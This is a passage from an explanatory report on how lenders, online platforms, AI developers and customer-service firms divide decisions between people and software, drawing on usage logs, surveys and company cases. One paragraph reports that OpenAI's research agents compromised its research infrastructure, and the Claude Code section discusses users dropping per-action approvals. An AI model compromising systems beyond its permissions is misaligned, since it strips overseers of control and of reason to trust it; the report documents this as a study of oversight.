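Lenders rely on human judgement more than stock markets do. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes how American lenders process car loan applications. Software checks the applicant's credit score, debts and income and the car's value, then approves the application, rejects it or refers it to a credit analyst. It refers applications that fall outside the limits for automatic approval or have missing or contradictory details. The analyst does not see all the information behind the software's recommendation and makes an independent judgement. This should reduce the double counting that Agarwal and colleagues found when radiologists saw an AI's estimate.

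Lenders differ widely in how they divide loan decisions between software and analysts. Seven, including Capital One and Ford Credit, relied almost entirely on software. Analysts decided more than half of the loans at Nissan's finance company and all of them at Fifth Third Bank. These shares barely changed between 2018 and 2022, so the mixed arrangement was more than a brief stage on the way to full automation. The data can't show how closely analysts reviewed the applications, which has mattered legally in the EU since the SCHUFA judgment on credit scores.

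Upstart (2026), an American online lending marketplace, reports that 91% of its loans in the first half of 2026 were fully automated, compared with 92% a year earlier. The figure covers only loans that went ahead, and fewer than one in five requests for an interest rate end in a loan. It also counts human work only when Upstart's own staff do it. For car and home loans, it covers the process only up to approval, because some places require a person to act before the borrower gets the money.

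The average combines products with very different shares of fully automated loans. Upstart said in its *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that just over a quarter of its home loans were fully automated. Home loans are usually larger and involve more documents, so a human check is more valuable and software has more chances to make mistakes.

Upstart also still spends a lot on human work. Checking borrowers and servicing loans cost it $100 million in those six months, mostly for staff and servicing systems. The cost per loan fell to about $102, from $120 a year earlier, but the number of loans grew by 60%, so the total cost rose by 36%.

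### Loan officers against software

In the best direct test of human and automated decisions, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams randomly assigned 140,000 car loan applications to human underwriters or an algorithm (*Rise of the Machines*, 2025). The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

Human underwriters and the automated system did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did much worse on riskier and more complex ones. This is a problem for exception handling, which gives people the work they do worst relative to automation. Jansen and colleagues attribute the result partly to people's limited ability to analyse complicated cases and partly to conflicts of interest between underwriters and their employer.

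That experiment took place in stable conditions. Khoei tested what happened when the pandemic made past data a poor guide to who would repay. Nissan and Volkswagen were more likely to leave a decision to software when the borrower's credit score was above certain cut-offs. At Nissan, the chance of an automated decision jumped by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. Borrowers just above and just below a cut-off are otherwise much alike, so a difference in their default rates probably comes from how the lender made the decision.

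Khoei found no significant difference near the cut-offs before the pandemic, but afterwards automated loans were 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within three years. That is surprisingly large, given that only 2.7% of all loans in the sample defaulted in that time. The estimate applies only to the small group of loans whose treatment depended on the cut-off, so its direction is more credible than its size. In a broader comparison, the three-year default rate rose by 2.6 percentage points more at fully automated lenders than at lenders that also used people.

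Human underwriters responded to the pandemic by making smaller and shorter loans. The software mostly kept working as before, although payment holidays and government support meant that credit scores overstated borrowers' financial health. The gap between the underwriters and the software narrowed once lenders had new data to update their models.

A lender could therefore keep underwriters to handle conditions its models have never seen. But keeping them helped little in this case, because lenders that used both methods moved only about 2.6% of their loans from software to people. They had too few trained underwriters to move more.

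### Discretion and discrimination

Human discretion can also allow prejudice to affect decisions. In 2018 and 2019, American lenders refused about 18% of Black mortgage applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used confidential records to find out why. Most mortgage applications go through government-approved software that can't use race. Lenders see its recommendation but don't have to follow it, and often apply stricter standards.

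Once Bhutta and colleagues accounted for the recommendation and for measures of risk such as credit scores and debts, lenders still refused Black applicants 2 percentage points more often than White applicants. The gap was about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A similar study of the early 1990s found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants. Part of the remaining gap probably reflects risks the researchers couldn't observe.

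The software itself recommended approval less often for Black applicants, whose credit scores were more than 40 points lower on average. Removing race from the decision therefore leaves most of the difference in refusals. It is also hard to know how much software contributed to the improvement since the 1990s, because lenders now comply better with fair-lending law.

Evidence from business loans is more favourable to automation. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) found that when traditional banks automated their processing of loans under an American pandemic scheme, they lent more to Black-owned firms. The lenders bore no credit risk, so the finding is about access and bias and provides little evidence on whether people or automated systems judge risk better.

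### How platforms label their decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act makes online platforms explain each decision to remove or restrict content and send a record of it to a public database. The record has one field for whether software detected the content and another for whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. In the six months to September 2026, the database received 3.8 billion records from 367 platforms, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated.

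That percentage mostly reflects shopping listings. Maynard's *DSA statements of reasons* reports that Google Shopping accounts for the large majority of all records, almost all of them for product listings it has taken down. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers only the eight largest social media platforms, and compares their database records for the second half of 2025 with the separate reports they publish.

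| Platform | Database records | Decisions as labelled in the database | In the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184 million | None fully automated | Extensive automation |
| TikTok | 169 million | 91% fully automated | A fairly similar share |
| Pinterest | 169 million | 99% partially automated | Very high levels of full automation |
| Instagram | 53 million | None fully automated | Extensive automation |
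| X | 0.2 million | Almost none automated | 21 million actions under its own rules, missing from the database |

These labels don't reliably show whether people or software do the work. TikTok's fully automated decisions alone make up about 24% of the records from all eight platforms. If Pinterest had labelled its partially automated decisions as fully automated, which would fit its own report better, fully automated decisions would make up at least 51% of the records.

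"Partially automated" could mean that a moderator approves each suggestion from the software, or that a moderator judges one image and the software then removes a thousand copies of it, a method Pinterest has described using. Nobody looks at most of the copies, so this report counts those cases as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to give platforms clearer definitions.

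X's label is the least believable, because X marked nearly all its decisions as manual yet made almost all of them on the day the content appeared. Many records are also missing from the database. YouTube reported taking, on its own initiative, about 30 million actions against users' content, but the database has only 170,000 of them. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* presents a new common template as a way to compare platforms and find such mismatches, and the template has at least made them easier to find.

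### How often moderation goes wrong

Platforms also report the accuracy of their own software, though none of the figures here comes from an independent test. TikTok reports 97.6% precision, which means that 2.4% of the content its software acted against was acceptable. It also reports 93.8% recall, which means that the software caught 93.8% of rule-breaking content. Facebook reports 96% precision but only 52% recall. It still reports 100% overall accuracy, which is possible after rounding if nearly everything people post is acceptable.

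Appeals provide a partial outside check on moderation decisions. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

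People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, so neither percentage is an error rate for all moderation. The figures also don't separate machines' decisions from people's. A dispute body may also find for the user because it has nothing to examine. The Appeals Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) reports that in the vast majority of its cases about suspended accounts, platforms do not supply the content it needs.

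### Check everything, or wait for the appeal?

A platform like TikTok can illustrate the rule for when review pays. Suppose a moderator earns $20 an hour and takes 30 seconds to check a removal, so each check costs about 17 cents. The error rate is 2.4%, as TikTok reports, and the moderator catches 60% of the errors.

| | Check every removal | Check only appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Checks needed to correct one mistake | 69 | 3.3 |
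| Cost of correcting one mistake | $11.60 | $0.56 |

The second column uses the EU's 30% reversal rate. If a wrongly removed video costs the platform $2 in lost advertising and goodwill, checking appeals is well worth the money, but checking every decision is not. Checking all of TikTok's 154 million fully automated decisions for the half-year would take about 1.3 million hours and cost $26 million, which a large platform could afford but would have little reason to spend.

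The platform's $2 figure leaves out the harm to users, and the same video may be worth $200 to someone who sells things through it. The cheaper system also does nothing for users who don't know they can appeal or don't bother to. Appeals don't catch harmful posts that the software missed, so platforms rely on users to report them.

### What the three have in common

All three industries handle an enormous number of cases, and a single mistake usually costs the firm little. Some mistakes show quickly and are easy to undo, but fewer than people often claim.

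| | Trading | Lending | Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a mistake shows | Within seconds or minutes | After months or years | Often within days, if the user appeals |
| Whether the firm can undo it | Rarely, though it can trade back at a cost | No, once the borrower has the money | Yes, by restoring the post |

After Knight's failure, the exchange cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved by 30% or more. Lenders don't get quick feedback and can't easily reverse a loan, yet some automate almost everything, because they spread the risk over many borrowers and charge enough interest to cover the expected losses. Upstart's average loan is about $7,800, so one bad decision does little damage.

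This works only while the mistakes are mostly unrelated. A lender can set its prices to cover a default rate of, say, 3% a year, but not a recession that makes its software wrong about thousands of borrowers at once. Each of Knight's orders was also harmless on its own. A reviewer who sees one case at a time may miss such a pattern, and would be too slow to stop orders sent as fast as Knight's. Firms can guard against it more cheaply by watching overall figures, such as money at risk, early missed payments or the share of appeals that succeed, and stopping the system automatically when one passes a limit.

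## How people use AI agents at work: usage logs and developer surveys

Lenders' and platforms' records show whether a person or a machine settled a case, but little about how they worked on it. AI companies' logs record the whole exchange between a person and a model, so they can show whether the person handed over a task or stayed involved. But these companies also sell the models, and most of the published evidence comes from two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI. The evidence is most extensive for software developers, who were the first to use AI agents at scale.

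### Handing over a task or working on it together

The Anthropic Economic Index tracks how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. To protect privacy, Claude itself classifies a sample of anonymised conversations by how the user worked with it.

| Type of conversation | Example | Group in the Index |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | "Translate this document" | Automation |
| Feedback loop | "Edit this email", then "make it more casual" | Automation |
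| Task iteration | The user and Claude revise a report together | Augmentation |
| Validation | The user asks Claude to check a finished draft | Augmentation |
| Learning | The user asks Claude to explain a concept | Augmentation |

Unlike in the experiments, "augmentation" here doesn't imply better results. A conversation counts even if Claude made the user's work worse.

In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) compares three samples from its chat service, Claude.ai. A few per cent of conversations fit neither group.

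| Month of the sample | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Anthropic's March 2026 edition reports another slight rise in augmentation in February. Anthropic still saw an underlying trend towards automation in the November data, because automation's share was higher than in January. Three samples are weak evidence of a trend, especially as Anthropic added features such as file creation and memory between them.

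The chat figures can also be misleading because coding has been moving from chat to agents. Suppose people bring 100 tasks to the chat service and delegate 50 of them. If 20 of the delegated tasks move to a coding agent, 30 of the remaining 80 are delegated, so the automation share in chat drops from 50% to 38% even though people delegate as much as before.

Businesses that build Claude into their own software through its programming interface (API) delegate much more than chat users do. The September 2025 edition of Anthropic's usage report, the first to cover these businesses, classed 77% of their use as automation. Office and administrative work, such as handling email and processing documents, had grown to 13% of API use by November.

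The automated share of API use then fell sharply by February 2026. This may not reflect much change in how businesses use AI, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had grown to a large part of the API sample. Developers often give Claude Code instructions as it works, so its growth in the sample could lower the automated share even if every business kept its arrangements the same.

Anthropic's June 2026 edition, the latest, compares Claude's decision-making autonomy across products on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code scores 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the gap arises because people delegate more to Claude Code on the same kinds of task. For blog posts and articles, for example, the median chat or Cowork conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session has one human prompt.

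Claude Code users choose more capable models more often, but a 0.26-point gap remains among conversations that use the same mid-range model. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy depends on how people design and use an agent as well as on what it can do.

### Why delegated work may still get a human check

If a refund clerk asks Claude to draft a reply to a customer, reads it and sends it from the shop's own email program, the log contains one instruction and one answer. The Index counts this as automation, but a human is in the loop because the reply doesn't reach the customer until the clerk sends it. The Index also counts feedback loops as automation, although the user has to look at the first result before asking for a change.

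API logs also don't show whether a person reviews the output. One of the automated uses that at least doubled its share between November and February was monitoring markets, proposing investments and informing traders. Anthropic sees the same API traffic whether a trader studies each proposal carefully or never opens it.

The error can also go the other way. If someone spends 13 rounds improving an article with Claude and then publishes the last version unread, the Index would count that as augmentation.

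The logs also don't show what happened to the work afterwards, such as whether a client accepted the report or a program failed a month later, so Claude rates each conversation's success without that information. By this measure, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, or 3 points when Anthropic compared similar tasks. These longer-term users also delegated less and iterated more. That could mean people learn to stay involved, but those who found Claude useless had probably stopped using it within six months.

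Claude's users also differ from the wider workforce. Anthropic linked the June logs to a survey of about 9,700 users. Roughly 30% of them worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. Only 12% were women, who delegated less than men even in similar occupations. Axios points out in *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Anthropic also has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary.

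### From approving each action to watching

Claude Code makes it easier to see how people supervise an agent, because Anthropic can follow a whole session. By default, the user must approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users can turn off these approvals, and they can interrupt the agent at any time.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all of Claude's actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

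Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring them, which would be a shift from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop. It argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that rules requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic isn't neutral on this question, since such rules would also make its product less convenient.

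The interruptions are limited evidence that users monitor the agent carefully. Only 32% of them supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns. The logs don't show how many of the other 97% they watched. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more correction.

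Users' attention may also drift, as it did among Google's employees in self-driving cars. But unlike driving mistakes, most coding mistakes do no harm until someone releases the code. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though that is about 8,000 actions in its sample of nearly a million.

About 73% of the API actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. This is an upper limit, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the computer can run).

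A firm that cared only about catching errors would want closer human oversight of complex tasks than of simple ones. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, told Axios that the most complex tasks are those where "Claude tends to struggle most", which makes oversight more valuable there. But approving every action becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Complex tasks may also come from experienced users, who tend to approve less.

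Claude Code partly makes up for this by stopping to ask the user. It does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asks more often than people interrupt it. In 35% of these stops it offers a choice between approaches, and in 11% it seeks approval before acting. This is exception handling in which the agent decides what counts as an exception, so it can't ask about a problem it hasn't recognised, just as a robotaxi can't ask for help with a closed lane it hasn't detected.

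The median turn in early 2026 lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in January, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. The increase was steady, without jumps when Anthropic released better models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

### Why developers keep agents on a short lead

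Developers who build agents for others also limit their agents' autonomy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and examined 20 deployments through interviews. It found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene.

The main reason was reliability. Developers found it hard to make sure an agent's work was correct, or even to test whether it was, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Limiting the steps helps because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it has an 82% chance of completing ten steps correctly but a 36% chance of completing fifty.

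The same arithmetic suggests that these limits could loosen quickly. An agent that gets 99.8% of steps right has a 90% chance of getting all fifty right. Agents can also recover from some mistakes, such as by fixing code after a test fails. The survey describes agents from 2025, so it is better evidence of why developers limit agents than of how many steps they allow now.

Besides reliability, the need to reorganise work is an obstacle to full automation. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) described interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. AT&T spent decades on a similar reorganisation before it could remove its telephone operators.

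### Who reads the code?

Before AI agents, many software teams had a rule similar to keeping a human in the loop. A programmer proposes a change, a colleague reads it and asks for any corrections, and the team then merges it into the main version of the program. Automatic tests also run, so the reviewer doesn't have to find every mistake by reading.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. The Next Web reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code and that human review has become the bottleneck there, as Amdahl's law predicts (*Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*).

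In a June 2026 study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that users made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Success depended more on how well users understood the problem than on whether they had trained as programmers.

Coding agents are common outside the laboratories too. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 86% of organisations said they used agents for production code, which customers or staff depend on. Only 42% trusted agents to lead development work, even with human oversight.

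Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which agents significantly increased the amount of code developers produced, but not the amount of software the firms shipped. Both this article and Hale's *AI agents are great at writing new code* (2026) identify human review as the bottleneck.

Suppose a developer used to write 100 lines of code a day, which took a colleague 30 minutes to review. With an agent, the developer produces 600 lines a day, which would take three hours to review. If the colleague has only one hour a day, the team can leave two thirds of the code waiting, review everything three times as fast, or merge some of it unread.

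There seems to be no reliable public figure for how much code companies merge unread. The record of a change usually shows who approved it and when, but someone who approves 600 lines after two minutes may have read only the risky part or nothing at all. The study of 700 firms suggests that much of the extra code is waiting for review, since firms that merged it all unread would probably have shipped more. The study can't rule out that firms merged some of it unread and then spent the time they had saved fixing faults.

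Even outside engineering, it is becoming unrealistic for Anthropic employees to read everything their agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. They calculate that non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all of their agents' output. In response, employees have built tools that make the agents' work easier to see, and they monitor the process as a whole.

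A firm can also save human review for the most important decision. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. As in the chains that Demirer and colleagues model, the engineer was involved in the release but not in the earlier steps.

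The engineer's approval is only useful if the engineer understands the repair. In interviews published by Anthropic, some of its employees worried that they were losing the deeper skills needed to write and critique code. One said that when producing output is so easy, it gets harder "to actually take the time to learn something". The interviews didn't measure skill loss, but these worries fit Catalini and colleagues' argument that people learn to check work by doing that work themselves.

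Software is also a poor guide to how quickly other professions will let agents work alone. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, compare it with the old version and usually undo the change, but a lawyer may need almost as long to check a contract as to write it.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

In its November report, OpenAI estimates that its researchers' agents completed 46% of the tasks delegated to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, with nobody stepping in.

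| Time the task would take a person | Completed unaided in March 2026 | Completed unaided in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The Rundown AI notes that researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better agents may not explain the whole increase. The change in tasks could have a large effect because success rates vary widely by task. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running finished models. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of task and raised the share of training-run checks from 10% to 40%, overall success would rise from about 30% to 47% even if the agents did not improve.

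Delegating a task to an agent can save time even if the agent fails more than half the time. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the researcher has to start again whenever it fails, delegating saves an average of 63 minutes. At a 23% success rate, it saves 21 minutes, about a third as much. Even at the higher rate, the researcher has to check every result, because more than half are wrong or incomplete.

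Researchers also rescue many tasks that would otherwise fail. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the excluded tasks were mostly open-ended research, where success is hard to define, the figures describe the part of the job that is easier to automate.

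Researchers now supervise several agents at once. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays (about 46 hours) per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had at least four running simultaneously at their daily peak. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day only monitoring that work could spend an average of about ten minutes on each hour of it.

In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the service it used for training, then brought it back with tighter restrictions and wider monitoring. Like Waymo after the incidents in closed lanes, OpenAI mainly limited where the machines could operate rather than going back to having a person approve every step.

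Even checking before publication can fail. On 6 October, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model, many with proofs that a computer could check. The next day it revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, with tasks weighted by how long they would take people. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings and can't be compared directly with OpenAI's success rate.

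People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and decide whether to release a model. In September, high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what its agents produced. But this division of work may be changing. When researchers discussed ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with them. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

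## Customer service and company reversals: surveys and cases

Companies have probably gone further towards replacing people with AI in customer service than in any other office function. Customers see a chatbot's answer as soon as the bot writes it, whereas a programmer can read an agent's code before releasing it. Companies typically use exception handling here, with staff as backup.

### How many companies have cut staff

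In July and August 2026, the research and advisory firm Gartner surveyed 275 customer service managers. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 21% said their organisation had cut staff because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over the previous 18 months. If the organisations that cut staff were about as large as the rest, the cuts removed roughly 3.5% of all service jobs at the surveyed organisations.

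The share of companies making cuts has hardly moved. Gartner (2025) found that 20% of 321 managers had cut staff because of AI by October 2025. More than 80% of organisations expected to do so, according to Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths* (2025). *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4% have had the return they expected from AI. That is less surprising if most of them now pay for both the AI and the staff.

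But the 21% probably understates how many companies are shrinking. CXM's *Most Service Leaders Are Expanding Agent Responsibilities, Not Cutting Jobs, Gartner Finds* reports Gartner figures in which 63% of managers said they were reducing frontline staff by not replacing people who leave. In the 2026 survey, 45% had frozen hiring, while only 20% used forced cuts. A manager who leaves vacancies unfilled may not think of this as cutting staff because of AI.

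Call centres can shrink considerably without dismissing anyone. Contact Center Pipeline (2026) puts annual staff turnover in American centres at 30–45%. At that rate, a centre with 1,000 workers would lose between 450 and 675 of them in 18 months. It could make Gartner's average cut by not filling between a quarter and just over a third of those vacancies.

### A global fall and growth in the Philippines

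*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, counts workers rather than companies. It puts call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, and before that it had not done so in any quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries.

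The Philippines, one of the main places where American companies send customer service work, is still adding jobs. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) cites industry association figures showing that contact centres and related back-office firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a 3.7% increase to 1.68 million.

The three sets of figures can all be right. The managers Gartner surveyed reported only cuts they attributed to AI, over 18 months. Revelio's figure covers two and a half years and includes job losses from any cause. The Philippine figure covers one country. If that country had a tenth of the world's call-centre jobs and added 3.7% in a year when the world total fell by 2%, jobs elsewhere would have fallen by 2.6%, only slightly faster than the world total.

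An American company can also let a bot answer the simple calls and send the difficult ones to Manila, where wages are lower. This would remove jobs in the United States and add some in the Philippines. Fortune (2026) describes American companies still hiring cheap offshore call-centre workers during the AI boom, and an argument that cheaper service raises demand for it. Contact Center Pipeline reports that the number of customer service representatives in the United States has fallen 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000.

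AI's contribution to the global fall is harder to estimate. Revelio's best evidence comes from middle-income countries, where call-centre jobs used to grow in step with other office jobs. After ChatGPT appeared, call-centre jobs stalled or declined while the others kept growing. A general slowdown would have affected both, but better websites and apps could still explain some of the difference, because they also give customers fewer reasons to call.

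Growth in the Philippines doesn't rule out displacement by AI either, since hiring might have been stronger without it. The Straits Times cites a study in which AI assistance helped support workers solve 15% more problems per hour. At that rate, a centre can handle the same number of problems with 13% fewer people, so it needs 15% more work to keep all its staff busy.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, launched a customer service chatbot with OpenAI in February 2024. OpenAI reports that in its first month the bot handled 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time staff.

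Those staff worked for outside suppliers. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that the company had needed about 3,000 of them and now needed a little more than 2,000. The bot had therefore automated two thirds of the chats but only about a quarter of the labour. A likely reason is that the bot takes the quick questions, as at the refund desk.

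In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality", and news outlets reported that the company was hiring people again. The new scheme had two workers, according to *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. Siemiatkowski hoped that the scheme would eventually replace the few thousand people still working for Klarna's suppliers. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the new workers were freelancers who chose their own hours and could work from anywhere in Sweden, with pay starting at 400 kronor (about $41). So Klarna was mainly changing who did the human part of the work, and the bot continued to do the rest.

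It is less clear what had gone wrong. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers complained that the bot gave generic answers and couldn't handle complicated questions. Klarna says that satisfaction did not drop and that customers rate the bot as highly as its staff. Both accounts could be true, because the bot gets easier questions and so may earn the same rating as the staff even if it does worse than they would on the same question.

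Siemiatkowski later said the headlines about a reversal were wrong, according to OODA Loop. By November 2025 the bot was doing the work of 853 people, and Klarna said it had saved $60 million. Yet its quarterly spending on customer service and operations had risen from $42 million to $50 million in a year. Klarna had calculated its first savings estimate against what it had expected to pay suppliers, and savings measured that way can grow while spending rises. Klarna also had 32% more active customers, so spending per customer fell by about 10%.

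### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs, saying that an AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) recounts that the bank was also offering staff overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. After the union challenged the cuts, the bank reversed them and apologised. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) notes that the bank called its decision to cut the jobs an "error". The bank let the 45 employees choose whether to keep their jobs, move to other work at the bank or leave.

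Even if the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week, that saving looks too small to replace 45 people. If each person spends 30 hours a week on the phone, the group spends 1,350 hours, and 2,000 calls would take that long only if they averaged about 40 minutes. If calls averaged six minutes, the bot would have saved the work of about seven people. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45, but it seems to have misjudged how much work was left rather than how well the bot answered. It restored the jobs, which did not require withdrawing the bot.

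### Ford

Over several years, Ford gave more of its quality checks to automated systems and let go of experienced engineers who used to do them. In 2026 it assigned 350 experienced engineers to quality work. At least some were former employees, but Illingworth's account is inconsistent on whether all were and doesn't give their terms of employment.

Charles Poon, a Ford vice-president, said the company had mistakenly believed that it could get a high-quality product by "just introducing artificial intelligence" and giving it the design requirements. His objection to relying on AI alone suggests that Ford kept its automated checks and added people, but it is unclear how much stayed automated.

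Illingworth judges Ford's decision to bring engineers back by its results. Ford's chief executive says lower warranty and recall costs have saved the company hundreds of millions of dollars, and in June Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality. But Illingworth dates the engineers' return to June, too late to improve the cars in the survey, which customers had already bought. Either some engineers returned earlier or something else improved the cars.

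The decision could still easily pay for itself. If each engineer costs $200,000 a year, 350 of them cost $70 million a year. A recall that costs $500 per car would cost as much if it covered 140,000 cars. One design fault can affect far more cars than that, whereas a bad chatbot answer usually affects one customer.

### A replacement that has held

IBM's AskHR, a program that answers employees' HR questions, now handles 94% of them without passing them to a person, according to Illingworth. The other 6% are complex cases that need human judgement. As with Klarna's chats, the share of the work automated is probably lower than 94%. IBM also sells AI tools, so it has a reason to publicise a high figure.

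In February 2026 IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, including for jobs "that we're being told AI can do". A company can automate one function and hire for others, so the announcement doesn't necessarily mean another reversal, with people going back to answering the questions AskHR handles.

### What the rehiring surveys count

Several surveys suggest that companies often regret replacing people with AI. *What You Lose in the Tunnel* (Information Age, Illingworth and Brown, 2026) reports the first three surveys in the table.

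| Survey | What the firm sells | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, 2026 | Recruitment | American and Canadian hiring managers who had cut a role mainly because of AI | Just under a third later rehired for the same or a similar role |
| Careerminds, February 2026 | Support for people who lose their jobs, paid for by employers | 600 personnel managers, all of whom had made redundancies in the past year | 35.6% had refilled more than half of the roles they cut |
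| Orgvue, April 2025 | Workforce-planning software | Business leaders | 39% had made people redundant because of AI, and 55% of those admitted wrong decisions |
| Gartner, July–August 2026 | Research and advice | 275 customer service managers | 7% had rehired after earlier cuts, and 11% planned to |

The results cover different groups. Information Age makes clear that the 32% of American hiring managers who have rehired for a role they cut because of AI is a share of only those who had cut such a role. Illingworth gives the figure without that qualification. Orgvue's result doesn't count rehiring, and a leader who regrets dismissing the wrong person may still want fewer staff.

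Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so it benefits if people believe companies cut too many staff. Its result is still plausible, because Gartner's figures are consistent with it. If all of the rehiring in Gartner's survey took place at the 21% of organisations that had cut staff because of AI, a third of those organisations have rehired.

Robert Half's figure of a third is a share of employers, though, not of jobs, so a manager who cut ten roles and refilled one counts the same as a manager who refilled all ten. If the 7% of organisations in Gartner's survey had each made the average cut and refilled half of it, they would have restored about 0.6% of all the service jobs, compared with the 3.5% that disappeared.

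Gartner has also published two forecasts that people sometimes repeat as findings. Gartner (2026) predicted in February that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. Gartner (2026) predicted in October that 30% of all employees replaced by AI would be rehired by 2029 if organisations didn't improve their workforce planning, which would leave 70% not rehired by then.

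### The cuts that don't make news

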